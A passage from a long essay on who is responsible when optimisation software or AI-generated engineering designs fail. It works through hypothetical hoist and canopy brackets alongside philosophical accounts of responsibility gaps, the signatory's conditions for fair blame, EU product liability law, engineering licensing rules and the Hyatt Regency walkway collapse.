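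The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Danaher summarises, compares people who use autonomous machines to people who supervise others. A chief engineer who gives a graduate an incomplete list of loads is responsible for the omission, even though the graduate did all the drawing. The comparison suits machine-generated design well, except that a good graduate, unlike the software, might have asked about sideways pulls.

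### Three accounts that lead back to people

Douglas and colleagues argue that computational design creates no responsibility gap. They take three accounts of responsibility for AI from the philosopher David Gunkel and apply each to design software.

Instrumentalism is the view that machines are tools, so the people who make and use them keep all the responsibility. Many engineers seem to hold this view. Cunha and colleagues, writing for mechanical engineers, call AI a powerful tool that cannot replace engineering judgement.

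Machine ethics seeks to build ethical decision-making into machines. An explicit ethical agent would apply an ethical theory to its choices, while an implicit one works within limits that its makers set to prevent harm. A program that rejects every bracket whose stress exceeds a limit is at most an implicit agent, so Douglas and colleagues assign responsibility for its output to the developers who set the limits.

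Hybrid responsibility assigns responsibility to some combination of people and machine. Douglas and colleagues discuss two versions, by F. Allan Hanson and Deborah Johnson, who disagree about whether the machine bears any moral responsibility. Both versions leave people responsible, so Douglas and colleagues argue that all three accounts converge.

None of Gunkel's three accounts leaves a responsibility gap, but their agreement proves less than it seems to, because all three are replies to that problem. The paper also claims that they give people capacity responsibility. In the ordinary sense, any competent adult has that capacity, and Matthias never denied it. Douglas and colleagues include awareness of consequences in their definition, which brings it closer to Matthias's conditions. But then they have to show that someone was, or should have been, aware of this particular danger, which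 the three accounts do not establish.

### Whether the machine shares the responsibility

Hanson argues that responsibility for an action belongs to the whole combination of people and things that carried it out. The designer could not have drawn the bracket's shape herself, and the software would have done nothing without the loads and goals she specified. He adds that a learning system may become so complex that nobody can tell which part produced a decision, but that we can still hold the combination responsible.

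This accurately describes how the bracket came about but gives the patient little guidance about whom to approach. People who blame someone normally want that person to admit a fault and do better. The designer and the people at the tool developer can do this. Blaming the combination adds nothing unless someone says which of its members must act. Gunkel worries that anyone in such a network can deny having a share of the responsibility, or claim that the outcome was too complex for any person to answer for.

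Johnson agrees with Hanson that, causally, the user starts the process, the system carries it out, and the developer gave it the ability to do so. But she holds that a computer system has no moral responsibility because it has no mental states and cannot be aware of what it does. It can act without a person's immediate involvement, but any purpose in its behaviour comes from its developers and users. This is plainly true of a topology optimisation program, which lowers a number and contains nothing that represents a patient.

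An AI agent is a harder case because it can give reasons for a design and apologise when the design fails. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) concludes that we should take an objective attitude to such systems, treating them as things to understand and manage, rather than respond with resentment or other "reactive attitudes", the feelings with which we hold one another responsible. On this view, AI does not undermine our ordinary ways of holding people responsible.

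According to Danaher, Christian List thinks some AI systems can be responsible, comparing them to group agents such as companies, which can have a certain form of moral and legal responsibility. But a company has money to compensate a patient and directors who can be questioned. An AI agent has neither unless people provide them, so blaming it could leave the patient worse off.

Johnson's reply would no longer hold if a machine became aware of what it was doing, but the designer would still not be excused. Two engineers who both skip the same check can each deserve full blame, and adding a third culprit does not lessen it.

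Credit seems to work differently from blame. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, discusses an argument by Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who use AI to produce work remain open to blame for its faults but earn less praise for its merits. This makes sense if people earn praise for skill and blame for carelessness, though it may look unfair to the hoist's designer, who would get little credit for an elegant bracket and full blame for a broken one. Most of the skill in the bracket's shape may have come from the machine, but she still had a duty to ask how nurses use a hoist.

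### How to divide blame between designer and tool developer

Douglas and colleagues divide responsibility by role. The designer is responsible for the specification, meaning whether the product suits its purpose and whether its stated requirements are right. The tool developer is responsible for faults that come from the software, such as a wrong prediction of strength. Either may be excused by showing that they did nothing wrong, could not have known, could not have acted otherwise, did not cause the harm or lacked the capacity to be responsible, but not if they were negligent.

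Applied to the hoist bracket, the division looks like this:

| Cause of the failure | Who must explain it | When that person deserves blame |
|---|---|---|
| The designer left out the sideways pull | Designer | If she could reasonably have learned of it |
| The designer chose an unsuitable metal | Designer | If available data showed it was unsuitable |
| The software calculated the stress wrongly | Tool developer | If reasonable testing would have found the error |
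| The software ignored a safety limit the designer entered | Tool developer | If reasonable testing would have found the error |

Responsibility for default settings is harder to assign. Suppose the software divides the bracket into blocks that are too large, and the designer accepts the setting without checking it. The tool developer chose a poor default, and the designer relied on it. Both should have to explain their choices, and how much blame each deserves depends on the information the software gave her about its limits. The same is true when an AI agent supplies a missing load and the designer accepts it.

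Tool developers have familiar ways of avoiding accountability. Douglas and colleagues take four from Helen Nissenbaum: too many people worked on the system, all complex software has bugs, the computer made the mistake, and the developer has disclaimed liability. Paul de Laat adds a fifth, that nobody can see how the system reaches its results. This fifth excuse is weak for an evolutionary search. Its developers cannot predict which design will win, but they know how the software encodes and scores each candidate, so they can at least investigate why a bad bracket scored well, even if they cannot explain it.

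Matthias has since put more weight on the power of companies. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". His point also applies to design tools, because a large developer can write disclaimers into every licence that a small design firm can rarely negotiate away.

### The failure that nobody could have foreseen

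Douglas and colleagues hold designers and developers wholly accountable for a design fault unless it comes from an unforeseen interaction between the product's materials and its generated shape.

Suppose the hoist bracket is made by 3D printing, which leaves tiny pores in the metal, and the evaluator treats the metal as solid. A pore 0.3 mm wide takes up about 0.1% of the cross-section of a rod 10 mm thick, but 9% of the cross-section of a strut 1 mm thick. A search that replaces thick rods with many thin struts can therefore turn a harmless defect into a dangerous one. Engineers now know about pores, so the designer could hardly claim ignorance. But the first firm to print such struts and the developer of its software might both have had a good excuse.

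A responsibility gap exists only if using the machine gives people an excuse they would not otherwise have had. The test is to compare the machine's bracket with the same bracket drawn by hand. If an engineer with the same information would also have had an excuse, the failure is an accident and the machine has not changed who is to blame. Defining a gap as any harm for which nobody deserves blame would include this exception, but it would also include the lost Mars vehicle, which Matthias treats as an ordinary accident.

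When a machine introduces a flaw, the designer and the tool developer may each have some excuse, because each lacks knowledge that one person doing both jobs would have had. An engineer who draws 1 mm struts by hand, after years of using 10 mm rods, knows she is trying something new and has a reason to order a test. A designer who receives the struts from a machine may not realise that they are outside the range anyone has tested. The tool developer knows that range but never sees the bracket.

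Still, the excuse is weak, because engineers can expect such surprises even if they can't predict the next one. Lehman and colleagues' collection shows that searches can exploit errors in the evaluator, so releasing an unusual shape without a physical test is a known risk. Douglas and colleagues describe computational design as a form of experimentation. If they are right, firms should complete the experiment with laboratory tests before they hang a patient from the result.

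The remaining case is the bracket that passed every reasonable test and still failed. That is an ordinary accident, and nobody deserves blame for it. People still owe the patient an account of what happened, though the wording of the exception might seem to release them from giving one. The tool developer must also correct the software's model of the material, as the paper insists, and tell other users. After that, a second failure from the same cause could not be excused on the same grounds.

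In one sentence, the paper lists the computational system among the parties that might be blameworthy, which conflicts with its conclusion that only people can be responsible. Blaming the system would not resolve the exception either, because a program that could not have known about the pores would have the same excuse as its makers.

### Several gaps, and which one matters most in design

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the problem into four responsibility gaps and argue that each has its own causes. They also point out that gaps arise without learning machines, because a large organisation can divide a decision among so many people that nobody deserves much blame for it.

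The culpability gap is the one Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame. It matters because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims may go without compensation, and an angry public may look for a scapegoat.

In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their actions to one another. Suppose the patient's family asks why the bracket had such a thin web, and the designer replies that the software found it to be the lightest option. That may be true, but it does not explain why nobody considered a sideways pull. A record of who entered each load, and why, would help the designer more than an account of how the search works.

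A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens. If a public hospital used a private company's software to approve the bracket and the company kept its method secret, the hospital could not tell citizens why the bracket had passed.

The active responsibility gap comes before any harm. People who build or use AI may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The designer who sees the bracket as the software's work may feel no need to visit a ward. Klenk describes a similar danger, that people may treat generative AI as a collaborator whose judgement they can defer to.

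For generated designs, this last gap probably matters most, because closing it can prevent the accident. It can also arise when people wrongly believe there is a responsibility gap. Douglas and colleagues worry that designers may stop believing they are wholly responsible for generated products. A designer who wrongly thinks she is not wholly responsible may check less carefully, and her mistake can injure someone even though philosophers could easily assign the blame.

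Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a "fatalist" for presenting the gap as new and intractable. They call Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller "deflationists" for pointing out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller accept such failures if people have made the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed. The reply is that bridge builders have settled standards of care, while it is disputed whether anyone can set similar standards for AI.

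The most serious culpability gap in generated design comes from the lack of an agreed standard of care. Engineers have designed ordinary beams for generations and can say what a careful designer would have checked, but they have much less experience with generated brackets. If no standard requires a physical test, a designer who skipped one can say that she did what everyone else does. Engineers can remove this excuse by agreeing on a standard, because it doesn't come from the unpredictability of the search. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on new rules or technical tools alone, and propose a broader approach that they call meaningful human control.

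### Philosophers who deny the gap

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts replies to the idea of a responsibility gap into those that doubt the gap exists, those that accept it without much concern and those that treat it as a serious problem.

Daniel Tigard is among those who doubt that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to include new technologies. Danaher summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm to people, they can answer for it and there is no gap. If we cannot, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, then there is no one we ought to blame, so there is still no gap.

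The second half of the dilemma is convincing about blame, because demanding a culprit for a true accident is a mistake, though a natural one. It is less convincing about accountability and compensation. Even if nobody did wrong, a patient with a broken hip may reasonably want to know what happened and to have the hospital bills paid.

Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), puts the burden on those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when the gaps occur and explain why we should worry about them. Comparing the machine's bracket with a hand-drawn one is a way to specify when they occur. The comparison suggests that gaps in design are rare, which supports Königs's scepticism more than it supports Matthias.

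*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace much of the dispute to older disagreements about responsibility, especially about how much weight to give reactive attitudes such as resentment. If they are right, learning more about optimisation machines will not settle the dispute. Two people could agree on everything that happened to the hoist and still disagree about blame, because one thinks blame must be deserved and the other thinks it is mainly a way to express resentment and make people more careful.

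Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the problem is that many people are responsible. He defends "strict moral answerability", which applies to anyone who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. His example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he would show contempt for the parents if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation of what happened, an assurance that he took care and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

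This moral duty to answer differs from strict liability, under which a court can order someone to pay no matter how careful they were. The driver must answer even if he avoids blame by showing that he took proper care. Kiener offers this duty as the best explanation of what we expect from people like the driver, but does not claim to have proved that it exists.

The hoist's designer fits his description. She contributed to the fall and had a duty to guard against it, so she owes the patient an answer even if the sideways pull was impossible to foresee. The tool developer may owe one too, though it contributed less directly. Several people might therefore have to answer for a single bracket. That is better for the patient than having nobody, but each could truthfully say that they took care and that someone else knows more. If five people each explain a part, the patient may still have no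 clear idea of what went wrong.

### Whether a gap could be welcome

Danaher accepts that gaps in responsibility can occur and argues that some of them are worth having. He starts from tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and a person does some wrong whatever they choose. For example, a doctor may be able to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the consequences. Handing it to a machine may do less harm, because no person has to carry the burden of the decision. We would lose this benefit if we insisted on finding a responsible person anyway.

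He claims only that some gaps are worth having, and he warns that certain machines could make tragic choices more burdensome.

Danaher's argument for welcoming a responsibility gap does not apply to the hoist bracket. Nobody had to choose between two obligations when listing the loads, because including a sideways pull would have added a few grams of metal and wronged no one. The argument applies to harder design choices, such as how stiff to make the front of a car, where extra stiffness might protect the people inside but injure pedestrians more severely.

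An ordinary optimisation machine cannot make that choice for the designer. She must either decide how much each group's safety counts before the search starts or pick a design from the Pareto front afterwards. If she accepts the software's default weights, she is relying on the tool developer's choice. An AI agent that set the weights itself would come closer to the delegation Danaher has in mind. But it would relieve mainly the designer, while the pedestrians would bear the risk and have nobody to ask why the weights were set that way.

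## When it is fair to hold the signatory responsible

Whatever philosophers conclude about responsibility gaps, most professions decide in advance who is responsible by naming a signatory, the professional who approves a design and answers for it. *The Liability Question*, a Common Edge essay on AI in architecture, gives the usual view that architects cannot defend a decision by saying a model recommended it, because responsibility stays with the professional who accepted the output. Contracts, permits and insurance are all based on the assumption that such a person exists.

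Naming a signatory is useful because an injured person then knows whom to ask. But a firm could also name an employee at random, and nobody would think that employee deserved blame for a collapse. According to the essay, courts ask whether a professional made reasonable, informed decisions with the information available. This suggests that fairness also depends on whether the signatory could make an informed decision, and some cannot.

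### Four conditions for fair blame

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, hold that accountability must rest with at least one person who has both decisive control and informed understanding. They write about software, but the requirement carries over to physical design. For a signatory it comes to four conditions:

- **Access to the evidence.** She can see the loads, the limits, the evaluator's settings and any test results, as well as the finished shape.
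- **Competence.** She knows enough about this kind of structure and this kind of analysis to judge them.
- **Time.** She has long enough to make the checks that the design needs.
- **Authority to refuse.** If she says no, the design does not go ahead.

Suppose a company makes steel brackets for glass canopies. Its software generates 10,000 bracket designs for a canopy over a station entrance. At four o'clock a manager sends the best one to one of the company's engineers and asks her to approve it by five, when the 3D printers start. The designer entered the weight of the glass and snow but forgot the wind, which can lift a canopy from below. Some of the bracket's thin struts are strong in tension but will buckle when the force reverses.

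The signatory has an hour to judge one bracket and how it came to rank first, without having to review all 10,000 options. The number of options still matters because the best score tends to be too high, and more so when more options are scored, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Under the assumptions that made the best of 1,000 scores about 16% too high, the best of 10,000 would be about 19% too high.

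Whether the signatory deserves blame depends on the flaw. A competent structural engineer could read the list of loads in five minutes and would notice that wind was missing. If the list was in the file, the short deadline does not excuse her for overlooking the omission. If the manager sent her only a picture and a table of scores, she lacked the evidence, though she could have asked for it.

Now suppose the wind is on the list, but a badly shaped mesh hides a high stress. To find that flaw, she would have to repeat the analysis with other software, which might take two days. She could not have done this by five o'clock, so she does not deserve blame for missing it.

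She may still deserve blame for signing. By signing, she told the builder and the public that a competent person had checked the bracket properly, which was untrue. This is a different wrong from missing the flaw, and she would have committed it even if the bracket had been sound. Authority to refuse is therefore the most important of the four conditions. An engineer who has it can withhold her signature when she lacks the evidence, skill or time she needs.

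That authority may exist only on paper. If the manager can get a colleague to sign instead, the signatory's refusal protects her but not the people under the canopy. An approval form may also offer no way to reject a design. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems, concludes that restricting overseers' choices can improve safety and accuracy but may undermine their moral responsibility. Participants who had a choice saw responsibility as shared between themselves, the AI and its developer. These perceptions, which the participants' lack of expertise may have affected, do not settle who was responsible.

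Better records improve access. Yu and colleagues' software, which designed the floating wind platform, stores every stage of the work with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes, so outside auditors can reconstruct the calculations. But nobody can study a complete record of 10,000 candidates in an hour, so better access helps little unless the signatory also has more time.

### Moral crumple zones

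A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, blaming the nearest human protects the system's reputation and harms the person.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, but newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation.

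Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, is closer to what can happen in design. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. The autopilot had therefore not malfunctioned, and only the pilots were left to blame. The same reasoning can clear optimisation software of blame. If the bracket software converged and met every listed constraint, it worked as specified, and the engineer's decision to sign looks like the only error.

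The comparison has limits, because the pilots had under four and a half minutes between the sensors freezing and the crash, while the decision on a bracket can wait overnight. A signatory normally has far more control than the pilots did, unless an employer imposes a deadline that removes it.

The person nearest to an accident does not always take the blame. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. Investigations of structural failures are also slow and technical, which may protect engineers, although the drawings identify the signatory from the first day.

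*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in AI, where keeping a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for later harm. It also says that organisations use workers' professional judgement instead of analysing whether a technology suits the task. A company does this when it relies on an engineer to catch its software's mistakes on canopy brackets but has never tested the software on them.

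### Meaningful human control

A person can be "in the loop" without controlling anything that matters, for instance by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore demanded "meaningful human control", but few could say what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing, and argues that they apply well beyond weapons.

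Tracking means that a system's behaviour changes with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, for example, failed to track the relevant facts. It did well in tests only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

An engineer can test a design search in the same way, by changing a fact that ought to matter. The people behind the canopy project want it to survive the weather at the station. If the site were on an exposed coast rather than in a sheltered courtyard, the bracket should be stronger. With no wind among the loads, the machine returns the same bracket for both sites, so it is not tracking that reason. The test requires another run of the software and covers only the facts that someone thinks to change.

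People can also satisfy the tracking condition by restricting where a system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the company could sell the bracket only for canopies in enclosed halls, where no wind can lift them.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the tool developer's programmers know that the evaluator ignores buckling, but assume that a signatory will check for it. The signatory accepts responsibility for the bracket, but believes that the software checks for buckling. No one person then meets both requirements, even though everyone is conscientious.

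Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible for choosing to drink. An engineer who adopts design software without finding out what its evaluator leaves out may be responsible for a mistake she makes months later, when a deadline leaves her no time to investigate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say developers, in turn, have a duty to build systems that users can examine without undue difficulty.

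Tracing requires only one suitable person, who may not be the signatory. If the designer knew the software had no wind load and hid this from the signatory, the designer can answer for the bracket, but blaming her would be unfair. The four conditions therefore have to be applied to the signatory separately.

### The reply that she chose to sign

The engineer signed the design herself, and accepting responsibility is part of what she is paid to do. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, and an engineer who knowingly relies on a score she cannot check is in much the same position.

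The signatory is accountable for the design because, by signing, she agrees to explain it to anyone it harms. She can also agree in a contract to pay for the damage. But these agreements do not make her careless, so she deserves no blame if she checked thoroughly and missed a flaw that nobody could have found.

The choice to sign is also less free when an employer applies pressure. Cunha and colleagues observe that engineers with no bad intent may rely too much on AI because of time or cost pressure. Engineers can feel pressure without any threat from a manager if the last engineer who delayed a job was not given another.

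In a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and says that all the prisoners will die if Jim refuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Frances Kamm's view that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. The manager likewise created the engineer's choice, and the company saves about 15 hours of her time when she approves a design in an hour instead of checking it for two days. Unlike Jim, however, the engineer would protect lives by refusing. The manager therefore deserves some of the blame, but the engineer does too.

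How much responsibility the signatory keeps depends on what she stood to lose by refusing to sign and what danger she knew of. The prospect of losing a bonus is a poor excuse for approving a canopy that she thinks may fall. She has a much better excuse if the risk seemed remote and refusing would have meant losing her job and her right to stay in the country.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a government decision when many officials contribute to it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. Elish recounts that she used the Therac-25 as an example because the number of programmers and executives involved obscured the responsibility of key individuals.

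The canopy bracket could have a similar history. Years ago, someone wrote a standard list of loads without wind, because the company then made only indoor brackets. The designer reused the list, the tool developer's software gave no warning, the manager set the deadline and the engineer signed. Each could say that somebody else should have caught the omission.

Involving more people can also make the flaw more likely to go unnoticed. If four people each have an independent 50% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 94%. If each relaxes because three others are looking, and each person's chance drops to 10%, the combined chance is only 34%.

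Naming a signatory is a remedy for this because it gives one person a clear duty to check the design. But it can also create a moral crumple zone if investigators examine only the signatory's role. After an accident, they should also ask the other four people what they knew and what they could have changed.

### Interviews about surgical tools

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2022), in *Ethical responsibility and computational design*, asked people connected with bespoke surgical tools how they would divide responsibility for such work. Software would shape each tool to one patient's anatomy, a 3D printer would make it, and a surgeon would use it once.

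Three researchers interviewed 21 people in Australia between August and November 2020: five surgeons, five fabricators (who run the 3D printers), four developers of design software, three bioethicists, two regulators, a radiologist and a patient. Each interview took about 29 minutes, by telephone or video. The interviewer showed a diagram of four stages (scan, design, fabrication and use) and asked what was missing and who would be responsible for what. The lead researcher then sorted the answers into themes and discussed them with the other two.

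One theme was that responsibilities extend across stages. The interviewees gave surgeons and regulators duties in all four stages, but radiologists only in the scan. Another theme was that duties change as a tool moves from research to routine use. Developers do most of their work early and then maintain the software, but they remain accountable for it after they leave the day-to-day process.

A third theme was shared responsibility. Five interviewees held both the software developer and the fabricator responsible if a tool broke. Finally, some duties fell outside the diagram, so the researchers added two stages. In a consultation stage, the surgeon decides whether to use such a tool and obtains the patient's consent. A stage after the operation covers tracing faults and following up patients. No interviewee held the software itself responsible, though the interviewer did not ask directly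 about AI.

Among the interviewees, one bioethicist thought of shared responsibility as belonging to the whole group, while a software developer and a surgeon thought of it as separate responsibilities within the group. Douglas and colleagues see a problem with making everyone equally responsible, because a radiologist would then be as much to blame for a fabricator's carelessness as the fabricator. They limit collective responsibility to people who work together on something, such as a surgeon and radiologist on a scan, or the team that develops the design system. When contributions are very unequal, they prefer to divide responsibility in proportion to each person's causal contribution, because this gives people a way to settle disputes about their shares.

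Collective responsibility makes most sense for joint decisions. If a surgeon and a developer agree on the forces that a tool must withstand, and both forget twisting, it would be artificial to blame only one of them. Causal contribution is a less convincing measure of blame, because a radiologist's flawless scan may determine the tool's entire shape even though the radiologist did nothing wrong. It would be fairer to ask which duties each person neglected and whether they had the means to fulfil them.

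Interviewees expected surgeons to approve the scan and the finished tool, and one also held them responsible for design faults. Surgeons can refuse to use a tool, but few could judge the strength of a printed part. Douglas and colleagues worry about the extra workload, and there is also a danger that surgeons become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for faults in everyone else's work.

The study is small and includes only one patient, and none of the medical insurers the researchers approached responded. It shows what these professionals expect of one another, which may differ from what is fair.

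### Who pays for the harm

Suppose a gale lifts the canopy, the bracket fails and falling glass injures a commuter. In common-law countries she can sue the signatory for negligence if she can show that he or she owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent engineer and so caused her injury. Being in a hurry is not normally a defence. But employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, and the signatory's employer may also have been negligent in setting the deadline. Most of the money would therefore come from the company or its insurer. A self-employed engineer has no employer to share the cost.

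The tool developer's licence may contain a disclaimer. The commuter never agreed to the licence, so the disclaimer does not normally bind her, but it can prevent the company from recovering its losses from the developer. Say the company pays her €2 million and the software was half to blame. If the licence limits the developer's liability to a €20,000 fee and the court enforces that limit, the company bears €1.98 million.

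Professional liability insurance typically covers failures of reasonable care. Policies often exclude promises that go further, such as a guarantee that a structure will suit its purpose. If a policy also excluded AI-generated work, the company could be paying for insurance that did not cover the canopy. Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin (2026) warn that design and construction firms already use AI for important parts of their projects, and that many have not considered how this affects their liability. A firm that has not recorded which parts of a design came from AI would struggle to tell whether an AI exclusion applied. If it applied and the firm could not pay, the commuter might receive no compensation.

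The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes the need to prove that anyone was careless. The injured person must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers movable things, including those built into a structure, so it applies to the bracket but not to the station as a whole. It also covers software and the digital files that 3D printers use to make objects.

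The manufacturer is liable, which here means the company and not its employee. The company cannot reduce what it owes the commuter by blaming a third party. It can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) explains that member states may restrict this defence. The defence would fail here, however little time the signatory had, because engineers know that wind lifts canopies.

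The tool developer's position is less certain. A company that makes software counts as a manufacturer too, but design software is not a part of the bracket. The commuter would probably have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. That would be difficult if the designer left out the wind, and easier if the evaluator miscalculated the stress. If both companies are liable, she can claim the full sum from either, and no licence term can limit her claim. National law governs how the companies then divide the cost between them, so the disclaimer may still determine who finally pays.

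Under the directive, a court can also order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds once the commuter has made a plausible case. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the bracket was defective, though the company can still rebut the presumption. This gives manufacturers a reason to record who entered each load and how long each check took, and those records could also protect a signatory from unfair blame.

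Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes. The rules would not cover the loss of the Sleipner A platform, in which nobody was hurt. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after a product goes on the market, long before the end of most buildings' service lives. National law still allows claims for negligence or breach of contract.

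The directive applies to products that reach the market, or enter service, from 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", to "after 8 December 2026". Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law. Eversheds Sutherland reported in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had made no significant progress. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not yet published a draft law, although its government had indicated it would meet the deadline. Delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the state has put it into national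 law.

Britain is considering a similar change. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products and expects to report in late 2027.

No common European rule covers fault in the use of AI. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The commuter must still rely on national law to claim that the engineer herself was careless.

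## What professional standards require of the person who signs

Licensing limits who may approve a design, whereas courts decide who pays after a design has injured someone. In the United States, each state and territory licenses its own engineers, and NCEES, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, provides the exams. Candidates normally also need an engineering degree and several years of experience. The state board that grants a licence can suspend or revoke it.

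A licensed engineer's seal is a stamp or electronic mark with the engineer's name and licence number. States require it on the drawings for most large buildings, and a local building department will normally reject drawings without it. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, treats the seal as a personal attestation that the licensee controlled the work.

An engineer who seals a design must be competent, which means having the education or experience for that kind of work. Whatever tools she uses, she must also meet the standard of care, which is the skill and diligence that a reasonably prudent professional would use in similar circumstances. And she must be in responsible charge, which means directly controlling and personally supervising the work. Responsible charge is required however well the work is done, so an engineer can lose her licence for sealing a roof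 design she didn't control, even if the roof is safe.

### Control over the work in North Carolina

North Carolina defines responsible charge in rule 21 NCAC 56 .0701, part of the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Rules of Professional Conduct*. An engineer who delegates work must have "full professional knowledge of and control over the work". She must also:

- have and use the authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and when finished;
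- know its scope, needs, parameters, limitations and special requirements;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that she knows the work;
- accept full responsibility for it.

Suppose an engineer uses an optimisation machine to size the steel in the roof of a school sports hall. She can't intervene in every round of an hour-long search, but she can set the loads and limits, look at an early result, change the problem and run it again. She must know the search's parameters, such as the smallest bar size it allows, and its limitations, such as any kind of buckling that the evaluator ignores. If a parent asks why one bar is so thin, answering that the software chose it would not show that she knows the work.

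The engineer also has to prove that she was in responsible charge, by keeping calculations, drawings and other records.

Until May 2024, North Carolina engineers could exercise responsible charge only over employees. Tripp (2024), the board's lawyer, explains in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that they may now supervise subcontractors too, but must keep records of how they did it. Tripp also reprints a ten-question test by a former board member, Stacey Smith. It covers whether the engineer set the criteria, could require changes, was involved from start to finish and spent enough time to understand the details. Most of the questions suit software as well as people. For example, Smith asks whether the engineer knows the capabilities and methods of whoever does the work, which for an optimisation machine means knowing what its evaluator leaves out.

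If someone overrules an engineer and endangers the public, the same rule requires her to warn the employer, the client, the contractor, anyone else affected and any appropriate regulatory agency. An engineer who refuses to approve a dangerous canopy bracket therefore can't simply step aside while her manager finds a colleague to sign.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. In the disciplinary case that followed, *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals considered whether engineers remain responsible for a check they leave to someone else.

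The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, both hung from the same six steel rods from the roof. If each walkway put a load P on a rod, the connection between the rod and the fourth-floor walkway had to carry P. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, the upper running from the roof to the fourth floor and the lower from the fourth floor to the second. The second-floor walkway then hung from the fourth-floor one, so each connection between the fourth-floor walkway and an upper rod had to carry 2P.

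*The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) reports an estimate that even the original design could carry only 60% of the load the building code required. Doubling the load would reduce that to about 30%.

Daniel Duncan, the engineer who ran the project, had intended the fabricator to design these connections. But his drawings left out the loads on them, and the fabricator assumed that he had already designed them, so nobody did. Duncan then approved the two-rod arrangement and told the architect it was safe, but he had not done the calculations. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Neither man reviewed the fabricator's drawings of the change. A technician checked the sizes and materials, although the firm's procedures called for a more detailed check of connections whose failure would bring down the structure.

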